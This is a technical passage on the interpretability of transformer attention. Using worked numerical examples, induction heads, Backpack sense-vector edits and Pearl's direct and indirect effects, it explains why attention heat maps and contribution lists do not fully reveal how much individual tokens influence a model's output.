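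In BERT, d is 64, so the argument applies to texts of more than 65 tokens. It also applies to the frozen-stream models in which each head copies a block of 64 numbers. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) gives the same threshold, d + 1.

To deal with the ambiguity, Brunner and colleagues remove the part of the weights that lies in the null space and call the remainder effective attention. On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, effective and ordinary attention were identical in texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer. The large weights on the separator token in BERT's middle layers disappeared in effective attention, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that this token contributes little. But effective attention is harder to read as a set of shares, because it can be negative and need not add up to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* proposes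 a different projection that keeps the sum at 1.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that Brunner and colleagues had considered only the second half of attention, where the model adds up the values. Queries and keys must also be able to produce any alternative set of weights. They usually have far fewer dimensions than the text has tokens, so they cannot produce every possible table of scores. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore consider the weights more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues claimed, but still often not unique.

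Brunner and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, making the values as long as the token embeddings and adding the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. Backpacks already do this. In the main Backpack, every sense vector has 768 numbers and texts have at most 512 tokens, so their count does not rule out identifying the weights from the sum for one sense. But the prediction uses the total over 16 senses. A text of 50 words has 800 weights but only 784 conditions on them: 768 from the output and 16 from the requirement that the weights for each sense add up to 1. From about 50 words on, different weights can therefore give the same prediction even if no word is repeated.

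In a particular run, the model computes one set of weights, and we can read off those weights and the contributions that follow from them. But other weights and contributions could have produced the same output, so a correct prediction is no evidence that the heat map behind it is the only one possible.

### Editing the values while the weights stay the same

Experiments in which Hewitt and colleagues edited the sense vectors of a trained Backpack show the clearest practical benefit of fixed values. The transformer that computes the weights takes the word embeddings as input, not the sense vectors, so changing a sense vector does not change any of the weights on the same text. We can therefore calculate the change in the logits from the contribution formula without running the model again.

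Hewitt and colleagues used this to reduce gender bias. They had noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns favours the pronoun that fits the stereotype. It raises the score of "She" for "nurse" and lowers it for "developer". They tested 40 nouns in prompts such as "My CEO said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They divided the larger probability by the smaller for each prompt and averaged the ratios, so a model with no preference would score 1.

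The unmodified Backpack scored 4.34. Setting sense 10 of the profession noun to zero reduced the score to 2.88. Hewitt and colleagues then used a separate set of prompts to find how much to reduce sense 10 for each noun, which lowered the score to 2.16. An ordinary transformer scored 7.02, and removing an estimated gender direction from its word embeddings reduced the score only to 6.72.

Removing sense 10 eliminated 44% of the bias, measured as the distance from 1, and the fitted reduction eliminated 65%. The rest must come from other parts of the sum, such as other senses of the noun or the other words in the prompt. Sense 10 also encodes more than gender. For "nurse" it strongly favours "professional", so removing it affects that word too.

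These figures measure the effect of changing a value with the weights held constant, which causal analysis calls a direct effect. Swapping one word for another is a different test. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate bias with the prompt "The CEO believes that", after which a language model may give "he" a higher probability than "she", and note that the preference reverses if "nurse" replaces "CEO". In a Backpack, the swap brings in the 16 sense vectors of "nurse", but it also changes an embedding in the transformer's input, so the weights on every word in the prompt may change. The reversal shows that the choice of word affects the prediction, but not how much of the difference comes from the sense vectors.

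If we edit only the values, the weights stay the same until the text changes. In another demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues removed the association with "Apple" from the sense vectors of "MacBook" and put "HP" in its place. Given the opening "The MacBook is best known for its form factor, but", the edited model continued with "HP has continued with its Linux-based computing strategy". The edit affects the first new word only through the values. Once the model has generated "HP", the transformer computes the weights for the following words from a text that contains "HP".

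The same applies to their experiments on steering the topic of longer passages, which multiplied the sense vectors related to a chosen topic by up to 3.3. A classifier found the intended topic in 7.4% of passages from the unmodified model and in 35.3% at the strongest setting. The effect of each multiplication on the next word can be calculated exactly, but the rise over whole passages also reflects new weights, which the model computes from the words it has already written.

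## How a token acts through queries and keys

The contribution formula treats the attention weights as fixed, but the model computes them from the same text. Changing one token can therefore alter the output of attention both through that token's own value and through the weights on all the values, including other tokens' values. Calculus can separate these two effects.

### The derivative of the attention output

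Let tₖ be the embedding of the token at position k, and suppose we change it very slightly. With fixed values, the output of attention at position i changes at the rate

∂oᵢ/∂tₖ = aᵢₖ ∂vₖ/∂tₖ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (vⱼ − oᵢ) ∂sᵢⱼ/∂tₖ

Each fraction with ∂ is the change in the upper quantity per unit of change in the lower one.

The part before the plus sign, the value term, is the change in the token's own value, scaled by the weight on that token. If the weights stayed constant, this would be the only change. *Sessa* (2026) uses this term alone to compare how different architectures carry information forward from earlier tokens. Elhage and colleagues describe the same restriction as a thought experiment in which we run a model twice, recording the attention weights on the first run and imposing them on the second. With the weights fixed this way, the logits of a transformer without feed-forward networks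 are a linear function of the tokens.

The sum after the plus sign is the routing term, which comes from the softmax. When the score sᵢⱼ rises slightly, the weight aᵢⱼ rises at the rate aᵢⱼ(1 − aᵢⱼ), and every other weight aᵢₘ falls at the rate aᵢₘaᵢⱼ, as *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) sets out. Multiplying each change by its value and adding the results gives aᵢⱼ(vⱼ − oᵢ). So a higher score moves the output towards vⱼ, and moves it more when the weight is large and vⱼ is far from the current output. The remaining factor, ∂sᵢⱼ/∂tₖ, measures how strongly token k affects that score. The sum runs over all positions j because token k may affect many scores.

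In the review "Dull film.", the values were 3, −2 and 1, the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the output 1.8. The factor aᵢⱼ(vⱼ − oᵢ) is 0.84 for "dull", −0.76 for "film" and −0.08 for the full stop. "Film" has less than a third of the weight of "dull", yet the output is almost as sensitive to the score of "film" as to that of "dull". If a small change to "dull" lowered the score of "film" by 0.1 and altered nothing else, the output would rise by about 0.076. A list of contributions would show about 0.032 of that rise under "film", whose negative entry moves closer to zero, and nearly all the rest under "dull", which gains most of the weight that "film" loses.

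*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) derives the same two terms for a case in which each source affects only its own score, and calls them the "direct value gradient" and "routing feedback". In one variant, the scores depend on only some of a vector's coordinates. A change confined to the other coordinates does not change the weights, so its whole effect on the output is the value term, which is the change multiplied by the source's weight. Swapping one word for another, however, will usually also change the coordinates that the scores depend on.

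### What context-free queries and keys rule out

In the first layer of a transformer, the query and key at each position depend only on the token there and its place in the text. The score sᵢⱼ therefore depends on the tokens at i and j and on no others. If k is not the reading position, only the score sᵢₖ can change, and the formula shrinks to

∂oᵢ/∂tₖ = aᵢₖ [∂vₖ/∂tₖ + (vₖ − oᵢ) ∂sᵢₖ/∂tₖ]

The whole right side is now multiplied by aᵢₖ, so a small change to a token with a weight near 0 has almost no effect. In this case a heat map comes closest to showing influence, although two tokens with equal weights can still differ in influence because the part inside the brackets can differ. Elhage and colleagues likewise consider attention patterns straightforward to interpret when heads act in isolation.

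Even in the first layer, changing the token at the reading position can change all the scores, because that token supplies the query. In "Dull film.", replacing the full stop with a question mark could change the weights on both words, even though the full stop's weight on itself is only 0.1.

From the second layer on, a frozen-token-stream model computes queries and keys from the context stream as well. The score sᵢⱼ can then depend on a third token k, and the routing term includes

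aᵢⱼ (vⱼ − oᵢ) ∂sᵢⱼ/∂tₖ with j ≠ k

This expression is not multiplied by aᵢₖ, so token k can strongly affect the output even when its weight is close to 0. This can happen in RETAIN and in a Backpack, even though each has only one attention step that uses fixed values, because a recurrent network in RETAIN and a transformer in a Backpack have already mixed the context into the states used to compute the scores.

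### A selector word in the query

Suppose a two-layer model with a frozen token stream receives the four tokens "warm", "red", "blue" and "?", and must output the warm colour at the question mark. In layer 1, the question mark gives nearly all its weight to "warm" and copies the embedding of "warm" into its context stream. In layer 2, the query at the question mark depends on that copy and gives "red" a score of 4 and the other three tokens a score of 0. Since exp(4) is about 54.6, "red" receives a weight of 0.948 and each of the others 0.017.

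If "cold" replaces "warm", the query changes, "blue" gets the score of 4, and "red" and "blue" exchange weights. We assume that the keys of the two colours do not depend on the selector word. Their values are fixed, so they cannot depend on it either.

Let each value be a single number for how strongly it favours the answer "red" over "blue", with 1 for "red", −1 for "blue" and 0 for the other two tokens. The output of layer 2 then goes from 0.93 to −0.93. The selector word had a weight of 0.017 and a contribution of 0 both times, so the entire change is a routing effect. A heat map of layer 1 shows a large weight on "warm", but the value from "warm" in that layer favours neither colour, so adding up contributions over both layers still would not explain the choice.

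One of Kerce and Fox's examples may work this way. In "Tim saw a box and a key. He used it", one head of a frozen-token-stream model attended from "it" to "key". The weight was 0.303 with the nouns in one order and 0.409 with them reversed. Kerce and Fox interpret this as the head tracking the object that makes sense. If so, something in the text must make "key" more suitable than "box", and the obvious candidate is "used". That word would affect the weight through the query at "it", but we couldn't tell from the weight on "key" alone whether "used" was responsible.

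Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found selectors of this kind in Llama-70B, a large ordinary transformer. Their paper, *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, examines how the model picks items from a list. In certain heads, the query at the end of the prompt encodes a condition such as "is this a fruit?". The researchers took these queries from a prompt asking for a fruit and inserted them into a prompt asking for a vehicle from a different list. In one of these heads, attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list. When they replaced the queries in all the selected heads, the model rated the item that met the transplanted condition above the rest of the list in 86% of test cases. A head's query affects only its attention weights, so the whole effect must have started with a change in those weights.

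The transplant worked poorly when the question came before the list. Sharma and colleagues found that in this case the model relies more on checking each item as it reads the list and storing the result at the item's position. In a frozen-token-stream model, that result would be part of the context stream, so later attention could use it only through the item's key.

### A preceding token in the key

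Consider the text A B C D A, where each letter is a token, in a two-layer model with fixed values. In layer 1, every position gives all its weight to its predecessor and copies the predecessor's embedding into its context stream. Suppose the copy goes into coordinates that the position's own embedding leaves empty, so that later keys can distinguish a token from its predecessor. (A start marker gives the first A something to copy. The layer-2 head ignores the marker.)

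In layer 2, the query at the last A matches the key of any position that comes right after an A. Only B does, so B gets a score of 5 and the other four positions get 0. Since exp(5) is about 148.4, B's weight is 148.4/152.4, or 0.974.

If we replace the first A with E and run the model again, no position has A as its predecessor, so all five scores are 0 and all five weights are 0.2.

| Position | Predecessor | Weight from the last A | Weight after replacing the first A with E |
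|---|---|---|---|
| First A | Start marker | 0.0066 | 0.2 (now E) |
| B | First A | 0.974 | 0.2 |
| C | B | 0.0066 | 0.2 |
| D | C | 0.0066 | 0.2 |
| Last A | D | 0.0066 | 0.2 |

Suppose each token's value in the layer-2 head adds 10 to that token's own logit and nothing to any other logit. With the original text, the head adds 9.74 to the logit of B. With E in place of the first A, it adds 2. The replacement lowers the head's contribution to the logit of B by 7.74, even though the first A's value added nothing to that logit.

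Neither of the last position's attention rows shows this. A row is the set of weights one position gives to the positions it reads. In layer 1, the last A gives all its weight to D. In layer 2, it gives almost all its weight to B, and the first A gets 0.0066, the same as C. The first A has a large weight only in B's layer 1 row.

### Induction heads

This example is a simplified version of a mechanism found in many trained transformers. Elhage and colleagues discovered it in small attention-only models and named the second-layer heads induction heads. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally" and raises the probability that "Sally" comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) explains that an earlier head copies information from each token to the next, so the induction head can attend to a token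 because of what came before it rather than its own content.

This mechanism needs more than one layer. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, B and the second A initially have no information in common, so an earlier layer has to copy the first A to B's position.

Induction heads may be responsible for much of what language models learn from a prompt. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers and disabled attention heads in more than 50,000 tests. They consider the evidence for this strong and causal in small attention-only models, but mostly correlational in large ones. Kerce and Fox name induction heads as an example of the copying between positions that motivated their design.

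Fixed values do not prevent induction heads. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways a later head can use an earlier head's output: in its queries, in its keys or in its values. Fixing the values rules out only the third, which was the least important in the two-layer model they analysed. When they froze all attention patterns as recorded and removed the paths in which one head passes on what another has already moved, the loss changed little. The induction heads in the same model depended entirely on an earlier head whose output they used in their keys. Elhage and colleagues suspect that paths through values matter more in larger models, so the result may not hold there.

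*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a second way to build an induction head. In layer 1, the last A attends to the earlier A and copies its position in the text. In layer 2, the query uses this position to select the next one, which is B's. This version needs values that carry information about position, and some fixed-value designs do not have them. Replacing the first A would disrupt both versions, but the first A has a large weight in the last position's layer-1 row only in this one. In the key version, the large weight in that row is on D. The first A's weight there depends on how the model implements the copying, and is a poor measure of how much the output depends on the first A.

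Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continued with "Sally". An earlier analysis with frozen attention weights had traced this answer to the token "Sally". Kamath and colleagues do not consider that a useful explanation, because it doesn't show why the model attended to that token. They then removed the information "name of an aunt or uncle" from the keys at "Sally" in the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts. The intervention did not change those heads' values at "Sally", so its effect had to begin with their attention weights.

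### Negation in a Backpack

Hewitt and colleagues explain that a Backpack has to handle negation by redistributing its weights. A numerical example shows how large the routing effect of "not" could be.

Suppose "stayed" and "left" are a Backpack's two candidates for the next word in "The film was really good, so we". One sense vector of "good" adds 4 to the logit of "stayed" minus that of "left", and another subtracts 3. With weights of 0.7 and 0.1 on these vectors, "good" contributes 2.8 − 0.3 = 2.5, which favours "stayed". If "not" replaces "really" and the weights become 0.1 and 0.7, "good" contributes 0.4 − 2.1 = −1.7, which favours "left".

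If the other words contribute nothing to this difference, the change of −4.2 is the replacement effect of putting "not" in place of "really". But all of it appears under "good" in the list of contributions, where the entry for "not" is 0.

The weights in a Backpack are never negative, so "not" cannot reverse a sense vector and can only move weight to one that already points the other way. Hewitt and colleagues say they do not know whether Backpacks are as expressive as transformers.

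Kamath and colleagues found a related effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answered "grand" (large). When they suppressed the concept "opposite" in the queries of the relevant heads, the model began to predict "petit" and French synonyms for it. So the information that the prompt asked for an opposite acted at least partly through the queries, by determining where those heads attended.

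### Reading the maps of all layers together

A defender of heat maps could reply that rows should not be read in isolation. In the A B C D A example, the layer-1 map shows that B attended to the first A, and the layer-2 map shows that the last A attended to B. Together they show a path from the first A to the last position.

The maps help narrow down where to look, but they do not show what effect the copied A had once it reached B's position. The following three models have identical maps in both layers for the text A B C D A. They differ only in why the layer-2 head gives B a score of 5.

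| Source of B's score of 5 | B's weight with A in first place | B's weight with E in first place |
|---|---|---|
| The preceding A adds 5 | 0.974 | 0.2 |
| B's own embedding adds 5 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| B's own embedding adds 8 and the preceding A subtracts 3 | 0.974 | 0.999 |

Replacing the first A sharply lowers the weight on B in one model, doesn't change it in another, and slightly raises it in the third. No method that uses only the maps for the original text can distinguish these models.

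Multiplying the maps can even be misleading. The weight from the last A to B is 0.974 and the weight from B to the first A is 1, so their product is 0.974. But none of A's embedding reaches the last position through B, because with a frozen token stream, attention never passes on anything that an earlier layer has copied. In an ordinary transformer, the product describes information that travels through values. Elhage and colleagues show that when one head passes on what another has moved, the two act like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of theirs.

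The full product of the two maps also gives B a weight of only 0.0066, because B's only two-step path to the last position goes through C. But B is the token that the layer-2 head copies. The product therefore ranks the token that affected the selection far above the token that supplied the content, and it does not show which role each token played.

### When the weights are close to 0 or 1

Heat maps look most convincing when a head gives nearly all its weight to one token. Kerce and Fox tested their models with artificially sharpened weights and took the moderate loss of performance as evidence that the models had learned discrete algorithms. The routing term shrinks as the weights approach 0 or 1, so sharp weights might also reduce the routing problem.

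The term shrinks, but replacing a token can still have a large effect. In the A B C D A example, the weight on B increases with B's score at the rate a(1 − a), where a is that weight. The table shows how this rate changes when we vary the score for a match and hold everything else fixed.

| Score for a match | B's weight | Rate of change, a(1 − a) | B's weight after replacing the first A with E |
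|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.649 | 0.23 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.974 | 0.026 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.00018 | 0.2 |

The rate falls by a factor of about 140 as the score rises from 5 to 10. If this increase comes from doubling all the scores, each score also responds twice as strongly to a change in the embeddings, but the routing term still shrinks by a factor of about 70. Meanwhile, the replacement effect grows slightly because B has more weight.

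The derivative describes the effect of very small changes, but replacing one word with another is a larger change. When a head puts almost all its attention on B, nudging the first A towards E has little effect at first, because B's score is so far ahead. Replacing that A with E removes the whole lead.

Tokens with a weight near 0 present the same problem. D has a weight of 0.0066 in the original text, and small changes to its score make almost no difference. But if we replace C with A, D also has A as its predecessor, so its score rises to 5 and B and D each get a weight of 0.495. If the match score were 10, D's weight would rise from 0.000045 to almost 0.5. In general, a position with a very small weight a needs its score to rise by about log(1/a) to reach a weight of one half. The required rise is about 5 for a weight of 0.0066 and 10 for 0.000045. It grows slowly as the weight shrinks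 because softmax is exponential, so changing a single word can give a large weight to a token whose weight looked negligible.

Elhage and colleagues noticed that when an induction head attends confidently to a token, the gradient on the key is small. A gradient-based method will therefore assign little importance to the preceding token, even though that token determined where the head attended.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, wanted to predict how a language model's output changes when one of its internal vectors is replaced with its value from a different text. Testing every vector separately takes a lot of computation, so they estimated the effects from gradients. In the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B, the estimates missed many queries and keys whose replacement had a large effect, and many of these replacements changed the attention weights substantially. They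 corrected this by recomputing the softmax with the new query or key and using gradients only for the rest of the model. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less computation than two extra runs of the model, and it greatly reduced the number of important queries and keys that the estimates missed.

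## What changes when a token is replaced or removed

A text can only change by whole tokens, so the direct way to test a token's influence is to remove or replace it and compare the outputs. The measured effect depends on how much of the model we let change as a result.

### Removing a token from one attention step

The smallest removal hides a token from one reading position in one attention step. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that language models keep a position from reading later tokens by setting those tokens' scores to minus infinity before the softmax. Their exponentials, and therefore their weights, are then 0. We can hide any token k in the same way.

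The other tokens keep their scores, so their weights keep their proportions. To make them add up to 1 again, the softmax divides each of them by 1 − aₖ. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, derive the same renormalisation for removing a step from a language model's written reasoning. The new output is

o′ = (o − aₖvₖ) / (1 − aₖ)

and subtracting the old output gives the change:

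o′ − o = aₖ (o − vₖ) / (1 − aₖ)

The change depends on the token's weight and on how far its value is from the output. Suppose three tokens X, Y and Z have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values 1, 1 and −2, so the output is 0.4.

| Token removed | Weight | Contribution | Output without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.143 | −0.257 |
| Z | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.0 | +0.6 |

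Removing X and removing Z have effects of equal size, although X has two and a half times the weight, because Z's value is 2.4 away from the output and X's is only 0.6 away.

The change in output when a token is removed also differs from that token's contribution. Removing X takes away its 0.5, but the freed weight goes to Y and Z, whose average is −0.2, so the output falls by another 0.1. In the review "Dull film.", removing "dull" lowers the output from 1.8 to −1, a drop of 2.8, although "dull" contributed only 2.1.

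A token with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 0 contributes nothing, yet removing it doubles the output, because all the other weights double. The separator token in BERT, with its large weights and short value vectors, comes close to this case. Conversely, if two identical tokens with value v share all the weight, each contributes half of the output v, but removing either one leaves the output unchanged.

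We could also set aₖ to 0 after the softmax and leave the other weights alone. The output would then fall by exactly the contribution aₖvₖ. The contribution therefore measures the effect of an intervention, but an artificial one, because the weights no longer add up to 1. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed items from the attention layers of text classifiers and renormalised the remaining weights for this reason. Without renormalising, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training, and the classifier's output might tell us little about its normal behaviour.

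### Running the whole model again

Masking a token in one attention step leaves in place everything the token did in earlier layers. To find the full removal effect, we have to take the token out from the start and run the whole model again. If a′ⱼ are the weights in the new run, the output of a later attention step changes by

aₖ (o − vₖ) / (1 − aₖ) + Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ / (1 − aₖ)) vⱼ

where the sum runs over all tokens except k. The part before the plus sign is the renormalisation. The sum measures how far the new weights depart from a plain renormalisation because the remaining tokens have new scores. With fixed values nothing else can change in this step, provided the values carry no information about position.

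In the text A B C D A, the layer-2 head gives B a weight of 0.974 because B comes right after an A. If we mask the first A in layer 2 only, B's weight rises slightly, to 0.980. If we mask it in both layers, layer 1 can no longer copy it to B's position, so B's score drops to 0 and each of the four remaining tokens gets a weight of 0.25. Masking the first A in layer 2 alone therefore doesn't show that the head depends on it.

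Wei and colleagues point out that their renormalisation ignores changes to the keys and values of later steps, which they call second-order effects. In the A B C D A example, the changed key at B accounts for nearly all of the effect. The full rerun also did better in their own experiments. They ranked the earlier steps in a model's reasoning by importance, removed the top-ranked ones, and measured how far the log probability of later steps fell, with a larger fall indicating a better ranking. On mathematics word problems, rankings from removing text and rerunning the model scored 231 for one model, compared with 107 for rankings from the attention shortcut. In three other models, the full rerun also scored about two to three times as high as the shortcut.

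This comparison overstates the error from renormalising alone. The shortcut intervened in a single layer and skipped most or all later layers, which adds other errors. The test also removed text and reran the model, which is how the full method produces its rankings.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) compared a narrow and a broad removal in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. They gave BERT sentences with a hidden verb, such as "The boy that holds the keys ... to the movies", and checked whether it preferred "goes" to "go". When they stopped the verb's position from reading the subject noun over a range of layers, accuracy fell by about 10%. When they stopped every position from reading the noun, it fell by up to about 40%. Blocking attention in only one layer had almost no effect.

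Lasri and colleagues conclude that much of the information about the noun reaches the verb through other words. With a frozen token stream, this indirect route could affect later attention only through the weights.

### Direct effect, indirect effect and interaction

Replacing a token with another one changes its value from vₖ to v′ₖ and may change all the weights from aⱼ to a′ⱼ. With fixed values, the other tokens' values stay the same, and the change in the output splits exactly into three parts:

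direct effect = aₖ (v′ₖ − vₖ)

indirect effect = Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ) vⱼ

interaction = (a′ₖ − aₖ)(v′ₖ − vₖ)

The direct effect is the change in output from using the new value with the old weights. The indirect effect is the routing effect, which is the change from using the new weights with the old values. The interaction arises because the position's value and weight both change. For a very small change, the interaction is a product of two very small numbers and becomes negligible compared with the other two effects, which is why the derivative had only a value term and a routing term.

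Suppose "great", with a value of −3, replaces "dull" in "Dull film.", and the weights change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. We can calculate the output for every combination of old and new:

| | Weights from the run with "dull" | Weights from the run with "great" |
|---|---|---|
| Value of "dull" | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Value of "great" | −2.4 | −2.2 |

The direct effect is −2.4 − 1.8 = −4.2, and the indirect effect is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0. Together they would lower the output by 5.2, but the total change is only −4.0. The interaction of +1.2 accounts for the difference, because "great" moves the output towards a positive verdict but has less weight than "dull" had. Two runs of the model are enough to calculate all these numbers, because the mixed combinations require only the recorded weights and the fixed values.

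The direct and indirect effects are standard quantities in the study of causes. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is called a mediator. Pearl defines the natural direct effect as the change in the disease when a patient takes the drug but takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect is the change when a patient doesn't take the drug but takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it.

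For attention, the token is the drug and the weights are the aspirin. If Y(x, z) is the output with token x and weights z, and the original token x* becomes x, Pearl's definitions read

natural direct effect = Y(x, weights under x*) − Y(x*, weights under x*)

natural indirect effect = Y(x*, weights under x) − Y(x*, weights under x*)

These are the same differences as in the table. In medicine they are hard to measure, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. With a neural network, we can run both versions of the text and combine the results as we like.

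*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used Pearl's definitions to study gender bias in GPT-2, an ordinary transformer. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The researchers compared the probabilities of "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. They replaced "she" with "he" and treated the attention weights as the mediator. To get the direct effect, they ran the model on "he" with the weights from "she". To get the indirect effect, they ran it on "she" with the weights from "he".

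Vig and colleagues found that changing the weights of just 10 of the 144 heads in a version of GPT-2 produced as large an indirect effect as changing all of them. The direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, which surprised them because the model is non-linear. The interaction must have been fairly small in their data. Their direct effect is broader than aₖ(v′ₖ − vₖ) because it includes everything the replacement changes other than the weights under study, including mixed values and feed-forward outputs.

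### The split for A B C D A

When E replaces the first A in A B C D A, B's weight falls from 0.974 to 0.2. The table shows how much of each token's value the layer-2 head adds to its output, compared with the original run. It combines the two positions that hold an A.

| Token value | Direct | Indirect | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.007 | +0.387 | −0.193 | +0.187 |
| B | 0 | −0.774 | 0 | −0.774 |
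| C | 0 | +0.193 | 0 | +0.193 |
| D | 0 | +0.193 | 0 | +0.193 |
| E | +0.007 | 0 | +0.193 | +0.200 |

The coefficient of B falls by 0.774, entirely through the indirect effect. The direct effect only replaces 0.007 of A with 0.007 of E, so anyone who held the weights constant would conclude that the first A hardly matters.

Pearl also defines effects along a chosen path. To calculate one, we send the new token along that path only and give every other part of the model the input it would have received from the original token. Here, we let the layer-1 head copy E instead of A to B's position and leave the rest unchanged. B's weight falls by the same amount, so the whole effect on B's coefficient passes through this copy and the key that the model computes from it.

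The three formulas describe the output of one attention step. In a Backpack, the split carries over to the logits. For a frozen-token-stream model, the analysis must also include paths for the feed-forward networks, because a new token changes their outputs even if all the attention weights stay the same.

### Why one part is not enough

The interaction can be the largest of the three parts. Suppose we replace "new" with "dreadful" in "a new film". "New" has a weight of 0.02 and a value of 0, while "dreadful" has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 4. All the other tokens have a value of 0. The output rises from 0 to 3.6, and the reverse replacement lowers it from 3.6 to 0.

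| | "new" becomes "dreadful" | "dreadful" becomes "new" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | +0.08 | −3.60 |
| Indirect effect | 0 | −3.52 |
| Interaction | +3.52 | +3.52 |
| Total | +3.60 | −3.60 |

When "dreadful" replaces "new", the direct and indirect effects are both close to zero, because the value for "dreadful" matters only in combination with the weight for "dreadful". When "new" replaces "dreadful", each effect is almost as large as the total. Reporting only the direct effect could therefore give 0.08 or 3.60 for the same two texts, depending on which one is the starting point.

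Pearl proves a general rule that explains this. The total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, here 0.08 + 3.52. It also equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, here 0 + 3.60. The direct and indirect effects of the same change add up to the total effect in linear models, but not in general.

*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example of the same situation. A drug activates a protein, and the two attack a disease together. Neither does anything alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, but the drug works. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formula for this joint part, which it calls mediated interaction and credits to the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. For attention weights and fixed values, the formula reduces to (a′ₖ − aₖ)(v′ₖ − vₖ).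 Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) write in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that statisticians often treat this quantity as a nuisance, although it can carry important clinical information. In attention, it is the part of a replacement word's effect that comes from the weight and the value changing together.

The labels "direct" and "indirect" also depend on what the researcher changes. In *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, a paper on recognising emotions in faces, Rašajski, Makantasis and colleagues (2026) keep the image features fixed, replace the attention weights with random ones, and call the resulting difference a "Total Direct Effect". That name makes sense when attention is the cause being studied, but when the cause is a token, any effect that passes through the weights is indirect.

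### Masking, deletion and replacement

Masking a token everywhere, deleting it and replacing it can give very different results. For example, in the sequence A B C D A, C might attend to itself in layer 1 if it can no longer attend to B there.

| What happens to B | Text | Weights in layer 2 | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A B C D A | B gets 0.974 | 0.0066 |
| E replaces it | A E C D A | E gets 0.974 | 0.0066 |
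| Deletion | A C D A | C gets 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Masking in both layers | A (gap) C D A | All four remaining tokens get 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each intervention reduces B's coefficient to 0, but the effect on C ranges from no change to a weight of 0.980. Replacement shows the effect of having B rather than E in the text. Deletion shows how the model handles a shorter text, in which C immediately follows the first A. Masking shows what happens when B stays in place but no position can attend to it.

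Deletion also moves all later tokens one position earlier, which gives them different position vectors. Their queries and keys can therefore change even if the deleted word was irrelevant. If a frozen token stream carries word order, their values change too, and the formulas above no longer hold for deletion. Part of the measured effect then comes from the shift.

Masking avoids the shift, but it may not remove the token completely. In a frozen-token-stream model, the last token's own embedding stays in the final state even when masking blocks attention to it. Masking also creates texts with gaps, which most models are never trained on.

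When a token is replaced, the result depends on the substitute. Replacing "dull" with "great" tests something different from replacing it with "long", and no word is neutral in every context. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, analyse this problem for the internal parts of a model. They argue that a substitute deletes the original information and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The inserted information can make the model treat the input as a different one, or as something unlike anything in its training data.

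Li and Janson measured how much spoofing can matter with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They replaced the output of one GPT-2 attention head or feed-forward network at a time, trying several substitutes. Their preferred substitute was the constant that damaged the predictions least. For the median component, it did only 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as a value from a random other prompt, and 33% as much as the average value. None of these substitutes carries any information about the prompt, so the differences come from what the substitutes insert. A large effect is therefore weak evidence that the original information was important.

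Something similar probably happened when Kerce and Fox disabled the entire token stream in their default model. Filling it with zeros raised the loss from 2.85 to 3.89, but filling it with the embeddings of random tokens raised it only to 3.65. They write that random embeddings did more damage than zeros, but the losses they report show the opposite. Both substitutes destroy the original tokens, so zeros may have done more damage because the model never encountered a zeroed stream in training.

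### When the test misses a cause

Even a well-chosen removal can leave the output unchanged when the removed token was one of its causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains the problem with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it, so testing one rock at a time would lead us to conclude that neither did.

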